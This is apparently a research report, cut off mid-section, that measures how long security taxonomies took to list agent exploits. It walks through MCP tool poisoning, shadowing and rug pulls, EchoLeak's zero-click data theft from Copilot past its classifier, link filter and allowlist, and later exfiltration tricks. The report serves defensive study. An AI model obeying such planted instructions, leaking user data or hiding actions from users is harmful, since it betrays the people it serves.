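Prompt injection is a good first case to measure because all three taxonomies now include it and the three agent exploit classes build on it. In September 2022, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 ignoring its instructions when a user's text included an instruction to do so. The programmer Simon Willison described and named the attack in a blog post on 12 September. Goodside's posts came about a day earlier, which is too short a gap to matter in practice when measuring the lag.

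Preamble, an American AI security company, says it privately told OpenAI about the weakness in May 2022. Starting from that report would add about four months to each lag counted from September 2022.

Greshake and colleagues published their work on indirect prompt injection on 23 February 2023. The indirect form has its own column because the attacker no longer needs access to the chat, which is the most important difference for agents.

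| Taxonomy | Inclusion | Date | Lag for prompt injection | Lag for the indirect form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection | 1 August 2023 | 323 days | 159 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | 25 October 2023 | 408 days | 244 days |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Sections on direct and indirect prompt injection | 4 January 2024 | 479 days | 315 days |

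All but one of these lags measure the time until an exploit got its own entry. OWASP covered indirect prompt injection within LLM01, so its 159 days measure the time until the exploit was mentioned by name.

The ATLAS lag is counted up to the entry's created date. MITRE (2023) announced its new techniques for generative AI 12 days later, on 6 November. Counting to the announcement would make the lag 420 days. But ATLAS also had an update in October, so the entry may have been public before the announcement. The three taxonomies rank in the same order with either date.

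Ranking the three taxonomies by their lags in the table would be unfair, because two of them had no earlier edition to update. OWASP's list for language-model applications did not exist in September 2022, and its first finished version included prompt injection. NIST's January 2024 text was also a first edition. These two lags mostly reflect how long OWASP and NIST took to produce a document at all, so the formula for the expected wait doesn't apply to them.

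ATLAS already existed, and MITRE's list of updates shows one in October 2022, which may have been too soon to include prompt injection, and others in January, February and April 2023. Going by the entry's created-date, none of these updates added prompt injection, so the release schedule can't explain most of the delay.

The evidence MITRE used may explain more of the lag. According to the announcement, MITRE based the new techniques on incidents that users or researchers discovered in 2023, and two of its three case studies involve prompt injection. In one, a malicious website took over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and stole the conversation history. In the other, someone used prompt injection against MathGPT, an application that answered maths questions with GPT-3, and gained access to the host system's environment variables and the application's API key. After the September 2022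 examples showed that a model could be misdirected, MITRE may well have been waiting for evidence that attackers could get something valuable out of working products, as they did in these 2023 cases.

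## How long did poisoned tool descriptions take?

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) made tool poisoning public on 1 April 2025. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the technique for it has a created-date 363 days after that disclosure, and a sub-technique specifically for poisoned descriptions followed 486 days after the disclosure. OWASP has an entry called tool poisoning only in a list still in beta, and NIST doesn't appear to have one. All three taxonomies already covered the attack in general terms, because a poisoned description is a form of indirect prompt injection.

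### What the model reads and what the user sees

The model receives each tool's full description, but the user usually sees only the tool's name or a short summary. An attacker can therefore hide instructions to the model in the rest of the description, where the person approving the tool probably won't see them.

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, showed this with a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a piece of text called "sidenote". The tool's description tells the model to read two files on the user's computer, a settings file and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines. The model is to pass their contents as the sidenote, and the description claims the tool won't work otherwise. It also tells the model to explain the mathematics of addition at length and not to mention the files, since that might upset the user.

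The attack starts when the user connects the malicious server and asks for the sum of two numbers. The model reads the tool's description and opens the files as instructed. It then calls the adding tool with the two numbers and puts the contents of the files in the sidenote. The call goes to the attacker's server, so the attacker has the data before the user sees the correct answer.

Invariant Labs tried this on Cursor, and the agent sent both files. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of it, and even the expanded view hid the key. The settings file was a good target because it often holds credentials for the user's other MCP servers.

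The company said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier were also susceptible, but it ran both of its published experiments on Cursor and gave no success rate. The disclosure is good evidence that the attack worked on a popular product, but weaker evidence of how often it works or how well other products resist it.

### Shadowing and rug pulls

An agent connected to several servers reads all their tool descriptions together, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this tool shadowing.

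To test it, the company connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description included instructions for the email tool to send every message to the attacker's address, supposedly to prevent a technical problem, and a claim that the software would find the real recipient in the message body. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, the message went to the attacker.

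Shadowing is hard to notice afterwards because the visible log shows a trusted tool sending an email, as the user asked. The changed address appears only in the details of the call. Searching the log for calls to unfamiliar tools would not reveal the attack.

In a rug pull, a server offers a harmless tool description when the user first connects it, then replaces it with a malicious one after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compares this to attacks on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, where someone can upload a package and later add harmful code to it. A rug pull can also introduce a shadowing attack, so that a server the user checked and approved months ago starts redirecting email sent through another server's tool.

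These variations need different defences. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the client stores a checksum of the approved description and checks the description against it before running the tool. That should catch a description that changes, but a tool that was malicious at approval would pass every later check. For that case, the company wants clients to show users the full description and mark which parts the model can see. This only works if people read the descriptions, which is a lot of reading when an agent has dozens of tools. The company also recommends stricter boundaries between servers and suggests its own product for enforcing them, so it had a commercial interest in the problem it reported.

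### Why existing tests missed the attack

Invariant Labs itself calls tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, so the taxonomies arguably needed no new entry. *MCPTox*, a tool-poisoning benchmark published in August 2025, accepts this classification but gives a good reason for treating the attack separately.

Earlier benchmarks for indirect prompt injection put the malicious text in a tool's output, such as a web page that a search tool returns, so the model reads it only after calling a tool. A poisoned description reaches the model earlier, before it has chosen an action. *MCPTox* concludes that the earlier benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring tool poisoning. It also criticizes them for mostly using simulated environments, and tests the attack against real MCP servers instead.

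A developer in mid-2025 could therefore have tested an agent thoroughly against indirect prompt injection without learning anything about poisoned tool descriptions. The general entry was accurate, but it didn't specify where to put the malicious text.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the client, the software that connects the model to its tools. The researchers ran a poisoned server alongside an ordinary file-reading server and designed four attacks of increasing sophistication. The simplest checks whether the client prevents unauthorised file access through a hidden parameter. It closely follows Invariant Labs' example and targets the same Cursor settings file, but it targets a file called secret.txt instead of a private key.

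Testing clients as well as models makes sense because either can stop the attack. If a model obeys the description, a client that shows the complete call still lets the user refuse it.

### The plugin attacks of 2023

Attackers could misuse an assistant's tools before MCP existed. *Model Context Protocol Tool Poisoning Attacks* (slyracoon23, 2025), a personal blog post published four days after the disclosure, compared tool poisoning to attacks on ChatGPT plugins in 2023. In one, a malicious web page made ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin without the user asking. In another, ChatGPT read the user's emails and sent them to an attacker's server.

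In the Expedia example, the instructions came from a web page, and the attacker used a legitimate plugin because it happened to be available. In tool poisoning, the instructions are in the tool's description, so the user can be at risk without opening a malicious page or message. The plugin attacks are a useful precedent, but they use a different mechanism, so the lag here starts on 1 April 2025.

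The taxonomies already had categories for plugin risks that nearly fit poisoned tool descriptions. As slyracoon23 notes, OWASP's LLM list already included third-party plugins as a major risk. ATLAS had LLM Plugin Compromise, which MITRE later renamed AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name describes an attacker getting the agent to call a tool. It suits the Expedia attack well, but it covers only the later stages of tool poisoning, not how the tool became malicious.

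### The postmark-mcp backdoor

Attackers were using a form of tool poisoning on real users within six months. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a backdoor in postmark-mcp, an MCP server distributed through the public JavaScript registry npm. Koi said the server was stealing users' emails and called it the first malicious MCP server in the wild.

The postmark-mcp case is evidence that attackers will poison agent tools, but not that they use poisoned descriptions. MITRE cites it under Implementation, a separate sub-technique for tools whose code is harmful. One of MITRE's examples is an email tool that sends the requested message but adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The model doesn't have to follow any malicious instruction, so checking the description wouldn't reveal the attack. Installed copies can remain dangerous after the registry removes the package.

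The July 2026 version of ATLAS divides tool poisoning into three forms:

| Sub-technique | Where the attacker hides the attack | Must the model follow malicious text? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0110.000, Definition and Instructions | Descriptions, parameter names, examples and other text that explains the tool | Yes | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0110.001, Implementation | The tool's code | No | Realized |
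| AML.T0110.002, Runtime Response | The answer that the tool returns | Usually, though false data can also mislead it | Feasible |

MITRE labels the parent technique, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, as Realized, but it rates poisoned descriptions only as Demonstrated.

### Dates of inclusion

The table gives the lag from 1 April 2025 for each relevant entry.

| Taxonomy | Entry | Date | Level of match | Lag |
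|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection | 1 August 2023 | Broad coverage | −609 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, Indirect | 25 October 2023 | Broad coverage | −524 days |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | 4 January 2024 | Broad coverage | −453 days |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | 9 December 2025 | Broad coverage | 252 days |
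| OWASP MCP Top 10 | MCP03:2025, Tool Poisoning | 2025, beta only | Own entry, not final | Open; at most 274 days if the beta counts |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0011.002, Poisoned AI Agent Tool | 30 January 2026 | Named mention | 304 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0104, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | February 2026 | Named mention | 306 to 333 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | 30 March 2026 | Own entry for tool poisoning | 363 days |
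| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0110.000, Definition and Instructions | 31 July 2026 | Own entry for poisoned descriptions | 486 days |
| NIST AI 100-2 | None confirmed | None | Own entry | Open |

### OWASP's agentic and MCP lists

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 252 days after the disclosure. A poisoned description fits the list's first category, Agent Goal Hijack, but so does a malicious email or web page, so this counts only as broad coverage.

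Sotiropoulos and colleagues knew about MCP when they wrote the list, because they mention MCP cheat sheets among the documents OWASP had published since February 2025. An example in the list may well name tool poisoning. If one does, the lag to a named mention would also be 252 days.

The MCP Top 10 is a closer match. OWASP lists Tool Poisoning third, as MCP03, and defines it as an adversary compromising the tools or plugins a model depends on, or their outputs, to manipulate the model's behaviour. This short definition doesn't mention tool descriptions. It also includes outputs, which makes the attack harder to distinguish from another item on the list, prompt injection through contextual payloads. The vendor LatticeFlow AI has a more specific version of MCP03, which covers tampering with the schemas and metadata that describe a tool and names rug pulls and tool shadowing.

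OWASP's roadmap puts the MCP list in its third phase, a beta release with pilot testing. The final release comes next. Drafts don't count, so the lag for this entry has not ended. If the beta did count, the lag would be at most 274 days, because the beta came out in 2025, and OWASP would be at least 89 days ahead of MITRE.

The rule is rather harsh here because people already use the draft. The security vendor Cycode's guide, *OWASP MCP Top 10*, calls the draft version 0.1 and suggests a main defence for each risk. For tool poisoning, it recommends signing and pinning tools and scanning their descriptions. LatticeFlow AI lists three controls for the same risk. A developer who followed either could have protected an agent without waiting for the final list, although OWASP could still rename, merge or remove the entry.

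OWASP also covers the attack outside its ranked lists. MITRE cites an OWASP community page called "MCP Tool Poisoning" in entries dated 31 July 2026, so the page existed by then and may be much older. *OWASP Gen AI Security Project*, a summary by the consultancy Elevate of an OWASP guide to third-party MCP servers, also lists tool poisoning among the threats. Neither the page nor the guide is a Top 10 entry, so an early date for either wouldn't shorten the lag.

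*MCP-38 Threat Taxonomy*, dated 18 March 2026, argues that earlier work didn't adequately capture the poisoning of tool descriptions. It maps its own categories of MCP threats to OWASP's LLM and agentic lists and to STRIDE, an older scheme for classifying threats to software. People proposing a new taxonomy have a reason to find gaps in existing ones, and the beta of OWASP's MCP list already had a category for tool poisoning. The criticism is more convincing for OWASP's LLM and agentic lists, where a poisoned description falls under a much broader risk.

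### Partial entries in ATLAS

MITRE added a large batch of agent techniques in September 2025, but none of them was for tool poisoning. The closest by name was Tool Definitions, a sub-technique of Discover AI Agent Configuration. It covers an attacker reading the definitions to find out which tools an agent has, but not changing them.

The first entry for a poisoned tool was AML.T0011.002, Poisoned AI Agent Tool, with a creation date of 30 January 2026. It belongs to User Execution, a group of techniques in which the victim runs something harmful. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* in D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, preserves an earlier wording, in which a victim invokes a poisoned tool that then injects a prompt or calls other tools.

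That wording doesn't fit the disclosure very well, because the entry concerns the moment when the victim uses the tool, and shadowing works without any call to the poisoned tool. It seems fairer to count the entry as a named mention, with a lag of 304 days. A reader who gave the entry's title more weight could count it as an own entry, which would cut MITRE's lag by 59 days.

MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104) covers an earlier stage, in which the attacker puts the tool where people will find it. Vectra AI lists it in the February 2026 release. According to MITRE's description, these tools may contain a prompt injection, and attackers may publish them on GitHub, npm or agent tool registries. One of its examples is the OpenClaw registry, where researchers had shown in January how to distribute a poisoned skill.

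AML.T0104 is missing from the July file. AML.T0115.002, AI Agent Tools, almost certainly replaced it, because it repeats much of AML.T0104's text, including the registries and both references. The entry on rug pulls also supports this. The older version, MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, refers to three separate techniques for publishing poisoned models, datasets and agent tools, while the July version refers to AML.T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which has a sub-technique for each.

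The merger also removed the original creation date. AML.T0103 and AML.T0105 date from 28 and 30 January 2026, so the missing AML.T0104 probably dates from the same few days. Because this is only a guess from the numbering, the table uses the month of release.

### AML.T0110 and its sub-technique

MITRE created AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) on 30 March 2026, the same day as the rug pull technique (AML.T0109) and AML.T0010.005, which covers agent tools as a route into a victim's AI supply chain. The 363-day figure counts to that creation date. If AML.T0110 first appeared in the April update, the public waited between 365 and 394 days.

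MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry seems to have been narrower originally than it is now. The earlier wording is about attackers who compromise harmless tools that an agent already uses. It mentions altered descriptions and fits a rug pull well. But the addition tool in Invariant Labs' main example was malicious from the start, so a strict reader could say the entry didn't yet cover it.

The July version removes that problem. It covers tools that are malicious when first published as well as tools that become malicious later, and it lists agent skills alongside MCP servers. MITRE excludes attacks in which a harmless tool retrieves a malicious document, which belong under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning or indirect prompt injection. It also excludes cases where someone uses a tool's software package only to deliver ordinary malware, for which "malicious package" may be a better label.

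The new sub-technique, Definition and Instructions, closely matches the original disclosure. It describes shadowing, how a model may process instructions that a human reviewer can't fully see, and how the agent may not need to call the poisoned tool. Poisoned descriptions therefore took 486 days to get their own entry. For tool poisoning in general, 363 days is a reasonable figure, though there is some doubt about how much the first version covered.

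MITRE lists the sub-technique's maturity as Demonstrated, and its main source is Invariant Labs' notification. Invariant Labs had made the attack work on Cursor by the day of the disclosure, which should have been enough for that label. A lack of evidence therefore doesn't explain the wait as well as it might for prompt injection. A lack of releases doesn't explain it either, because MITRE updated ATLAS at least five times between the disclosure and March 2026.

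By July 2026, ATLAS covered all four steps of the attack. The attacker publishes the adding tool (AML.T0115.002), which enters the victim's system as a compromised agent tool (AML.T0010.005). The poisoned description (AML.T0110.000) then misleads the model, which sends out the files through a tool call (AML.T0086). At the end of 2025, ATLAS had only the last step.

A case study might have named poisoned tool descriptions before January 2026. If so, the lag to their first mention by name would be shorter, but the lag to their own entry would not change.

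### NIST's missed edition

NIST published the second edition of AI 100-2 on 24 March 2025, eight days before the disclosure. The edition covers poisoned tool descriptions only through its entry on indirect prompt injection.

The first two final editions came out 445 days apart. If NIST had kept to that interval, a third edition would have appeared around 12 June 2026, and the lag for tool poisoning would have been 437 days even if that edition had included it. If the 2025 edition is still the latest, the lag had reached 554 days by 7 October 2026.

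NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Cycode. Through that project, NIST could publish guidance for developers on checking tool descriptions well before the next edition of AI 100-2 comes out, but the guidance wouldn't add the attack to the taxonomy.

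## How long did zero-click data theft from enterprise copilots take?

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public on 11 June 2025. Fifty-seven days earlier, ATLAS had created a technique for the way the stolen data left the company, so the lag measured from EchoLeak is negative. But a researcher had shown the same trick on ChatGPT in May 2023, almost two years before ATLAS created the technique. OWASP mentioned EchoLeak by name 181 days after it became public. NIST's March 2025 edition already covered this kind of theft in general terms.

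### How the attack worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had it by mid-2024. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Copilot's collection included incoming mail, so a stranger could get text into the prompt by sending an email.

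The attacker's email contained only text, worded as if for the employee who received it, because an obvious command to Copilot would have triggered Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. Copilot then placed the email in the prompt beside internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions.

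Those instructions told the model to write the most sensitive information in its context into the address of a web link in the answer. A web address can carry data, as when a search term appears in the address of a results page, so opening the link would send the information to the attacker's server. Copilot had a filter that removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.

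At this point the attack still needed a click. Reddy and Gujral explain that the researchers removed that step by having the model produce an image instead, because the chat window fetches an image as soon as it displays the answer. The chat window loaded images only from approved domains, which didn't include the attacker's server but did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The chat window requested the image through Teams, which sent the data on to the attacker.

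The email also told Copilot not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

"Zero-click" is accurate but slightly overstates how little the employee had to do. The attack didn't require them to open the email or click anything, but it did require them to use Copilot for ordinary work.

### Report, fix and publication

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral date the first partial remedies to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory and the research came out on 11 June, between 131 and 161 days after the private report.

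*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's advisory, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, calls it "AI command injection", while Aim Labs called it "LLM Scope Violation". The taxonomies list the attack under still other names, so searching them for a phrase from the news would have been a poor way to find it.

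EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft reported no exploitation against customers, and MITRE classes EchoLeak as an exercise, its label for demonstrations by researchers. Outsiders can't easily check Microsoft's statement, because the stolen data would have travelled through a Microsoft service and the answer would have omitted its source. Nobody seems to have produced evidence against the statement in the following year.

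### The parts were older

Aim Labs researchers called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability discovered, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. Both claims should be read narrowly, since Willison (2025) described EchoLeak on the day of publication as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

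The parts of the attack can be traced through MITRE's case studies. The oldest comes from Greshake and colleagues' 2023 work on Bing Chat. They hid instructions on a web page in size-zero text, which made the assistant talk like a pirate, coax personal details out of the user and offer a link with those details in its address. The user still had to click the link to send the data.

In May 2023 the security blog Embrace the Red demonstrated a way to steal ChatGPT conversations without the user clicking anything. The attack began with a prompt on a public web page. When a user had ChatGPT read that page through a plugin, the answer included an image whose address contained the user's conversation. ChatGPT displayed the image automatically, which sent the conversation to an outside server. Two years later, EchoLeak also used an automatically loaded image to send data out.

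The same blog published an attack on Google's Bard in November 2023 that used a shared Google document. Google allowed images only from approved domains, so the researcher put the receiving script on Google's own hosting service, which was approved. EchoLeak's route through Teams exploited the same weakness, a list of trusted domains that included one an attacker could use.

Morris II, published in March 2024, was a self-copying prompt that spread between email assistants and leaked personal data from their users' mail. Its creators called it a zero-click worm more than a year before EchoLeak, but they tested it on a RAG-based email assistant, not on a commercial copilot used by thousands of companies.

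Two demonstrations in August 2024 came closer to EchoLeak. In one, Zenity sent an email containing false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked where to send a payment, Copilot gave the attacker's account and presented it as a trustworthy result. Like EchoLeak, this attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot through email, but it falsified an answer instead of stealing data.

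The other target was Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's chat messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how someone could obtain data from private channels they didn't belong to by posting in a public channel. In the demonstration, a user asked for a password-like key stored in a private channel. Slack AI replied with what looked like an error message and a link to log in again, and the link's address contained the key. Willison (2024) pointed out that the theft happened only if the user clicked the link.

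| Demonstration | Date | Way in | What the attacker got | Click needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 2023 | Open web page | Personal details | Yes |
| ChatGPT | May 2023 | Web page | The conversation | No |
| Bard | November 2023 | Shared document | The conversation | No |
| Morris II | March 2024 | Email | Personal data from mail | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Zenity) | August 2024 | Email | A false answer with the attacker's bank details | No, but the user had to make the payment |
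| Slack AI | August 2024 | Post in a public channel | A key from a private channel | Yes |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Email | Company data available to Copilot | No |

None of the earlier attacks stole a company's data from a commercial copilot without a click. EchoLeak was new because it combined these elements and got past several of Microsoft's defences in a row.

### Dates of inclusion

The next table gives each entry's lag from EchoLeak and, where it applies, from the ChatGPT demonstration. The second lag is a range because MITRE dates that demonstration only to the month. It doesn't apply to entries that name EchoLeak or cover a different way of getting data out.

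| Taxonomy | Entry | Date | Level of match | Lag from EchoLeak | Lag from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure | 1 August 2023 | Broad coverage | −680 days | 62 to 92 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, Indirect, and AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage | 25 October 2023 | Broad coverage | −595 days | 147 to 177 days |
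| MITRE ATLAS | AML.CS0021, case study on ChatGPT | 30 October 2023 | Named mention of the image trick | −590 days | 152 to 182 days |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Image scenario under prompt injection | By November 2024 | Named mention of the image trick | −193 days or lower | 579 days at most |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.039 | 24 March 2025 | Broad coverage | −79 days | 663 to 693 days |
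| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering | 15 April 2025 | Own entry for the image trick | −57 days | 685 to 715 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 30 September 2025 | Own entry for theft through tools | 111 days | Not applicable |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | 9 December 2025 | Named mention of EchoLeak | 181 days | Not applicable |
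| MITRE ATLAS | AML.CS0059, case study on EchoLeak | 30 June 2026 | Named mention of EchoLeak | 384 days | Not applicable |

### How ATLAS came to be early

LLM Response Rendering covers private data that a model includes in its response but the user can't see on screen. MITRE's main example is an image whose address contains the data. The user's software fetches the image from the attacker's server without any clicks, which sends the data to the attacker. This closely matches the last stage of EchoLeak.

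MITRE created the technique on 15 April 2025, while Aim Labs and Microsoft were still keeping EchoLeak private. A week later, on 22 April, MITRE added a case study on the Bard attack and revised the one on ChatGPT, which now lists LLM Response Rendering as the step that gets the data out. Given these dates, MITRE was probably catching up with the demonstrations of 2023 rather than acting on advance notice of EchoLeak.

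The negative lag also depends on the technique having appeared in the April 2025 ATLAS update. If it first appeared in the next update, in August, readers saw it 51 to 81 days after EchoLeak, and the lag was positive. April is much more likely, since MITRE dated a group of techniques and case studies to that month.

A month earlier, ATLAS had added two entries that describe how EchoLeak's email reached the model. In Retrieval Content Crafting, the attacker writes text that users' questions will bring up, and in RAG Poisoning, the attacker gets malicious text into the data that the system searches. Both entries came with the case study on Zenity's bank-details attack, which dates from 14 March 2025, 218 days after the demonstration. The case study came with eight techniques and four sub-techniques in total, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated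 into MITRE ATLAS*. None of the twelve covers the image trick.

By mid-April 2025, an analyst could have assembled most of EchoLeak from ATLAS. It had a technique for each of the crafted email, its retrieval, the indirect prompt injection, the leak and the image, and its Bard case study showed how to get around a list of approved domains. But ATLAS lacked a single account that joined these steps for an enterprise copilot.

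MITRE did not create the EchoLeak case study until 30 June 2026. A shortage of case studies does not easily explain the delay, because MITRE created several on similar attacks on 7 November 2025. One covered an attack on Slack AI that had been demonstrated 444 days earlier. EchoLeak was better known than most of these attacks, but its case study came almost eight months later.

The ATLAS case study also dates EchoLeak to May 2025, the month of the fix. Counting from that date would mean starting 11 to 41 days before the public knew about the attack.

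### Theft through an agent's tools

The technique from September 2025, AML.T0086, covers a different exit, the agent's own tools.

MITRE's case study on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, describes such an attack. Researchers at Zenity built a customer-service agent modelled on one made by the consultancy McKinsey. The agent monitored an inbox, looked up each customer's history and emailed the right consultant. The researchers emailed it prompts, first to discover its tools and data sources, and then to make it retrieve customer records and send them out by email. Incoming emails started the agent automatically, so no employee even had to ask it a question. Microsoft fixed the problem, although MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

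Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so EchoLeak couldn't send data out this way. The 111 days in the table are therefore a poor measure of how fast MITRE responded to EchoLeak, even though both attacks steal a company's data without a click.

MITRE rates AML.T0086 as Realized and AML.T0077 only as Demonstrated. The Realized rating doesn't mean that criminals have stolen data from an enterprise copilot through its tools, because AML.T0086 also covers tools that are themselves malicious, such as the postmark-mcp backdoor.

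### OWASP and NIST

OWASP's 181 days end at the announcement of the agentic list, in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues cited EchoLeak under Agent Goal Hijack. The announcement is separate from the list, but the same people led both and published them on the same day, so it seems fair to count the citation as a named mention. Agent Goal Hijack doesn't count as the attack's own entry, because it also covers attacks that steal nothing.

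OWASP's LLM list had the pieces much earlier. Reddy and Gujral matched each step of EchoLeak to the 2023 edition and needed five of its ten categories:

- prompt injection, for the email
- excessive agency, for retrieving an outsider's message along with internal data
- insecure output handling, for the link and the detour through Teams
- sensitive information disclosure, for the image and again for the Teams step
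- overreliance, for the instruction to hide the source

Whether the list covered the attack is arguable. It had a category for every step, but a developer who tested for the five risks separately could easily have passed each test and still shipped the flaw.

OWASP had already described the image trick that EchoLeak used to get data out, in a prompt injection scenario about summarising a web page. That scenario appeared in an edition published no later than November 2024, at least 193 days before EchoLeak was disclosed. The 2026 edition's wider entry on output handling, which also covers the trick, came 418 days after the disclosure.

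NIST published the second edition of AI 100-2 while Microsoft was still fixing EchoLeak. The two entries that fit the simple email attack, NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.039, also fit EchoLeak. NIST's example of forwarded mail differs from EchoLeak in how the data leaves, since forwarding is closer to theft through a tool. If indirect prompt injection alone counts as sufficient coverage, the first edition, from January 2024, already covered EchoLeak, and the lag is −524 days.

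### Which date to count from

The two lags for LLM Response Rendering, −57 days and roughly 700, measure different things. A company that read about EchoLeak on 11 June 2025 could almost certainly have looked up the image trick in ATLAS that day, and the negative lag is the right figure for that. It doesn't measure how quickly MITRE responds to news, since MITRE can't have been responding to something still unpublished.

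The ChatGPT demonstration is the better starting point for measuring response time because it was public, worked on a real product, and used the same mechanism to get data out without a click. ATLAS added an entry for the technique 685 to 715 days after that demonstration.

Dating the class from Morris II, which leaked data from a mailbox, instead of from the ChatGPT attack would still leave a lag of 406 days. One could argue for this later start because the ChatGPT attack stole a conversation, while the danger of an enterprise copilot is its access to everything an employee can read. The lag becomes negative only if the class is defined so narrowly that EchoLeak is its first member, and definitions that narrow would put almost every new exploit in its own class.

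A better argument for treating EchoLeak as new is that it showed three of Microsoft's defences could fail in one attack. Microsoft evidently knew about the attack's separate parts, because it had a defence against each: a classifier for injected prompts, a filter for links and a list of approved domains. Even a defender who had studied the demonstrations of 2023 could reasonably have learned something from seeing all three fail together.

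If only the combination is new, though, the count should end when an entry describes the combination. In ATLAS, that entry is the June 2026 case study, which came after 384 days. The figure of −57 days is measured from the start date of the full attack to the entry for one older part of it. It helps show what was available on the start date, but it would mislead in a comparison of how fast taxonomies work.

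MITRE also mentioned the image trick by name fairly quickly, in a ChatGPT case study that it created within about six months of the demonstration and that was public by early November 2023. The long delay was for the technique entry, which is where someone working through the matrix would look.

### Later attacks

Willison attributes these attacks' persistence to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Any system with all three is at risk, and a useful office assistant tends to have them. Blocking one way to send data out leaves others open, and researchers kept finding new ones after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

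In August 2025, the security company SafeBreach showed that malicious text in the title of a calendar invitation could take control of Google's Gemini. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title, and a later reply such as "Thanks" triggered the instructions. Among other things, the attack could put Gmail or calendar data into a web address and send it out through the browser. MITRE added a case study of the attack 359 days later.

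ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and read a connected Gmail account. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with the data included in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not see it. Researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests.

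OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from building or altering web addresses. An attack called ZombieAgent got around this by supplying a ready-made list of addresses, one for each character. ChatGPT leaked the stolen data by opening the address for each of its characters in turn. Willison (2026) describes a similar attack on Anthropic's Claude, in which a web page offered alphabetical links and the model followed them letter by letter, revealing the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by preventing its fetching tool from following links found in pages it had fetched.

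These server-side attacks don't fit LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) well, because the user's software never displays an image. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation fits better, because the agent sends the data in a request from its own browsing tool. A company that had blocked outside images after reading AML.T0077 would still have been exposed to these attacks.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), from the security company Varonis, describes data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot that takes a single click, which puts it just outside the zero-click class. The Cloud Security Alliance republished the account in June 2026. Willison also reported that Copilot Cowork, a newer Microsoft agent, could leak users' files.

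## How long did poisoned agent instruction files take?

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) disclosed the Rules File Backdoor attack on 18 March 2025. After 196 days, MITRE's ATLAS taxonomy gained a technique for altering an agent's configuration, and after 234 days it gained a case study on the attack itself. Poisoned instruction files still seem to have no entry of their own in ATLAS, and none is confirmed in the OWASP or NIST taxonomies. ATLAS divides the attack among entries for supply-chain compromise, agent configuration and prompt injection, so the lag depends heavily on which of those entries counts.

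### Why agents follow these files

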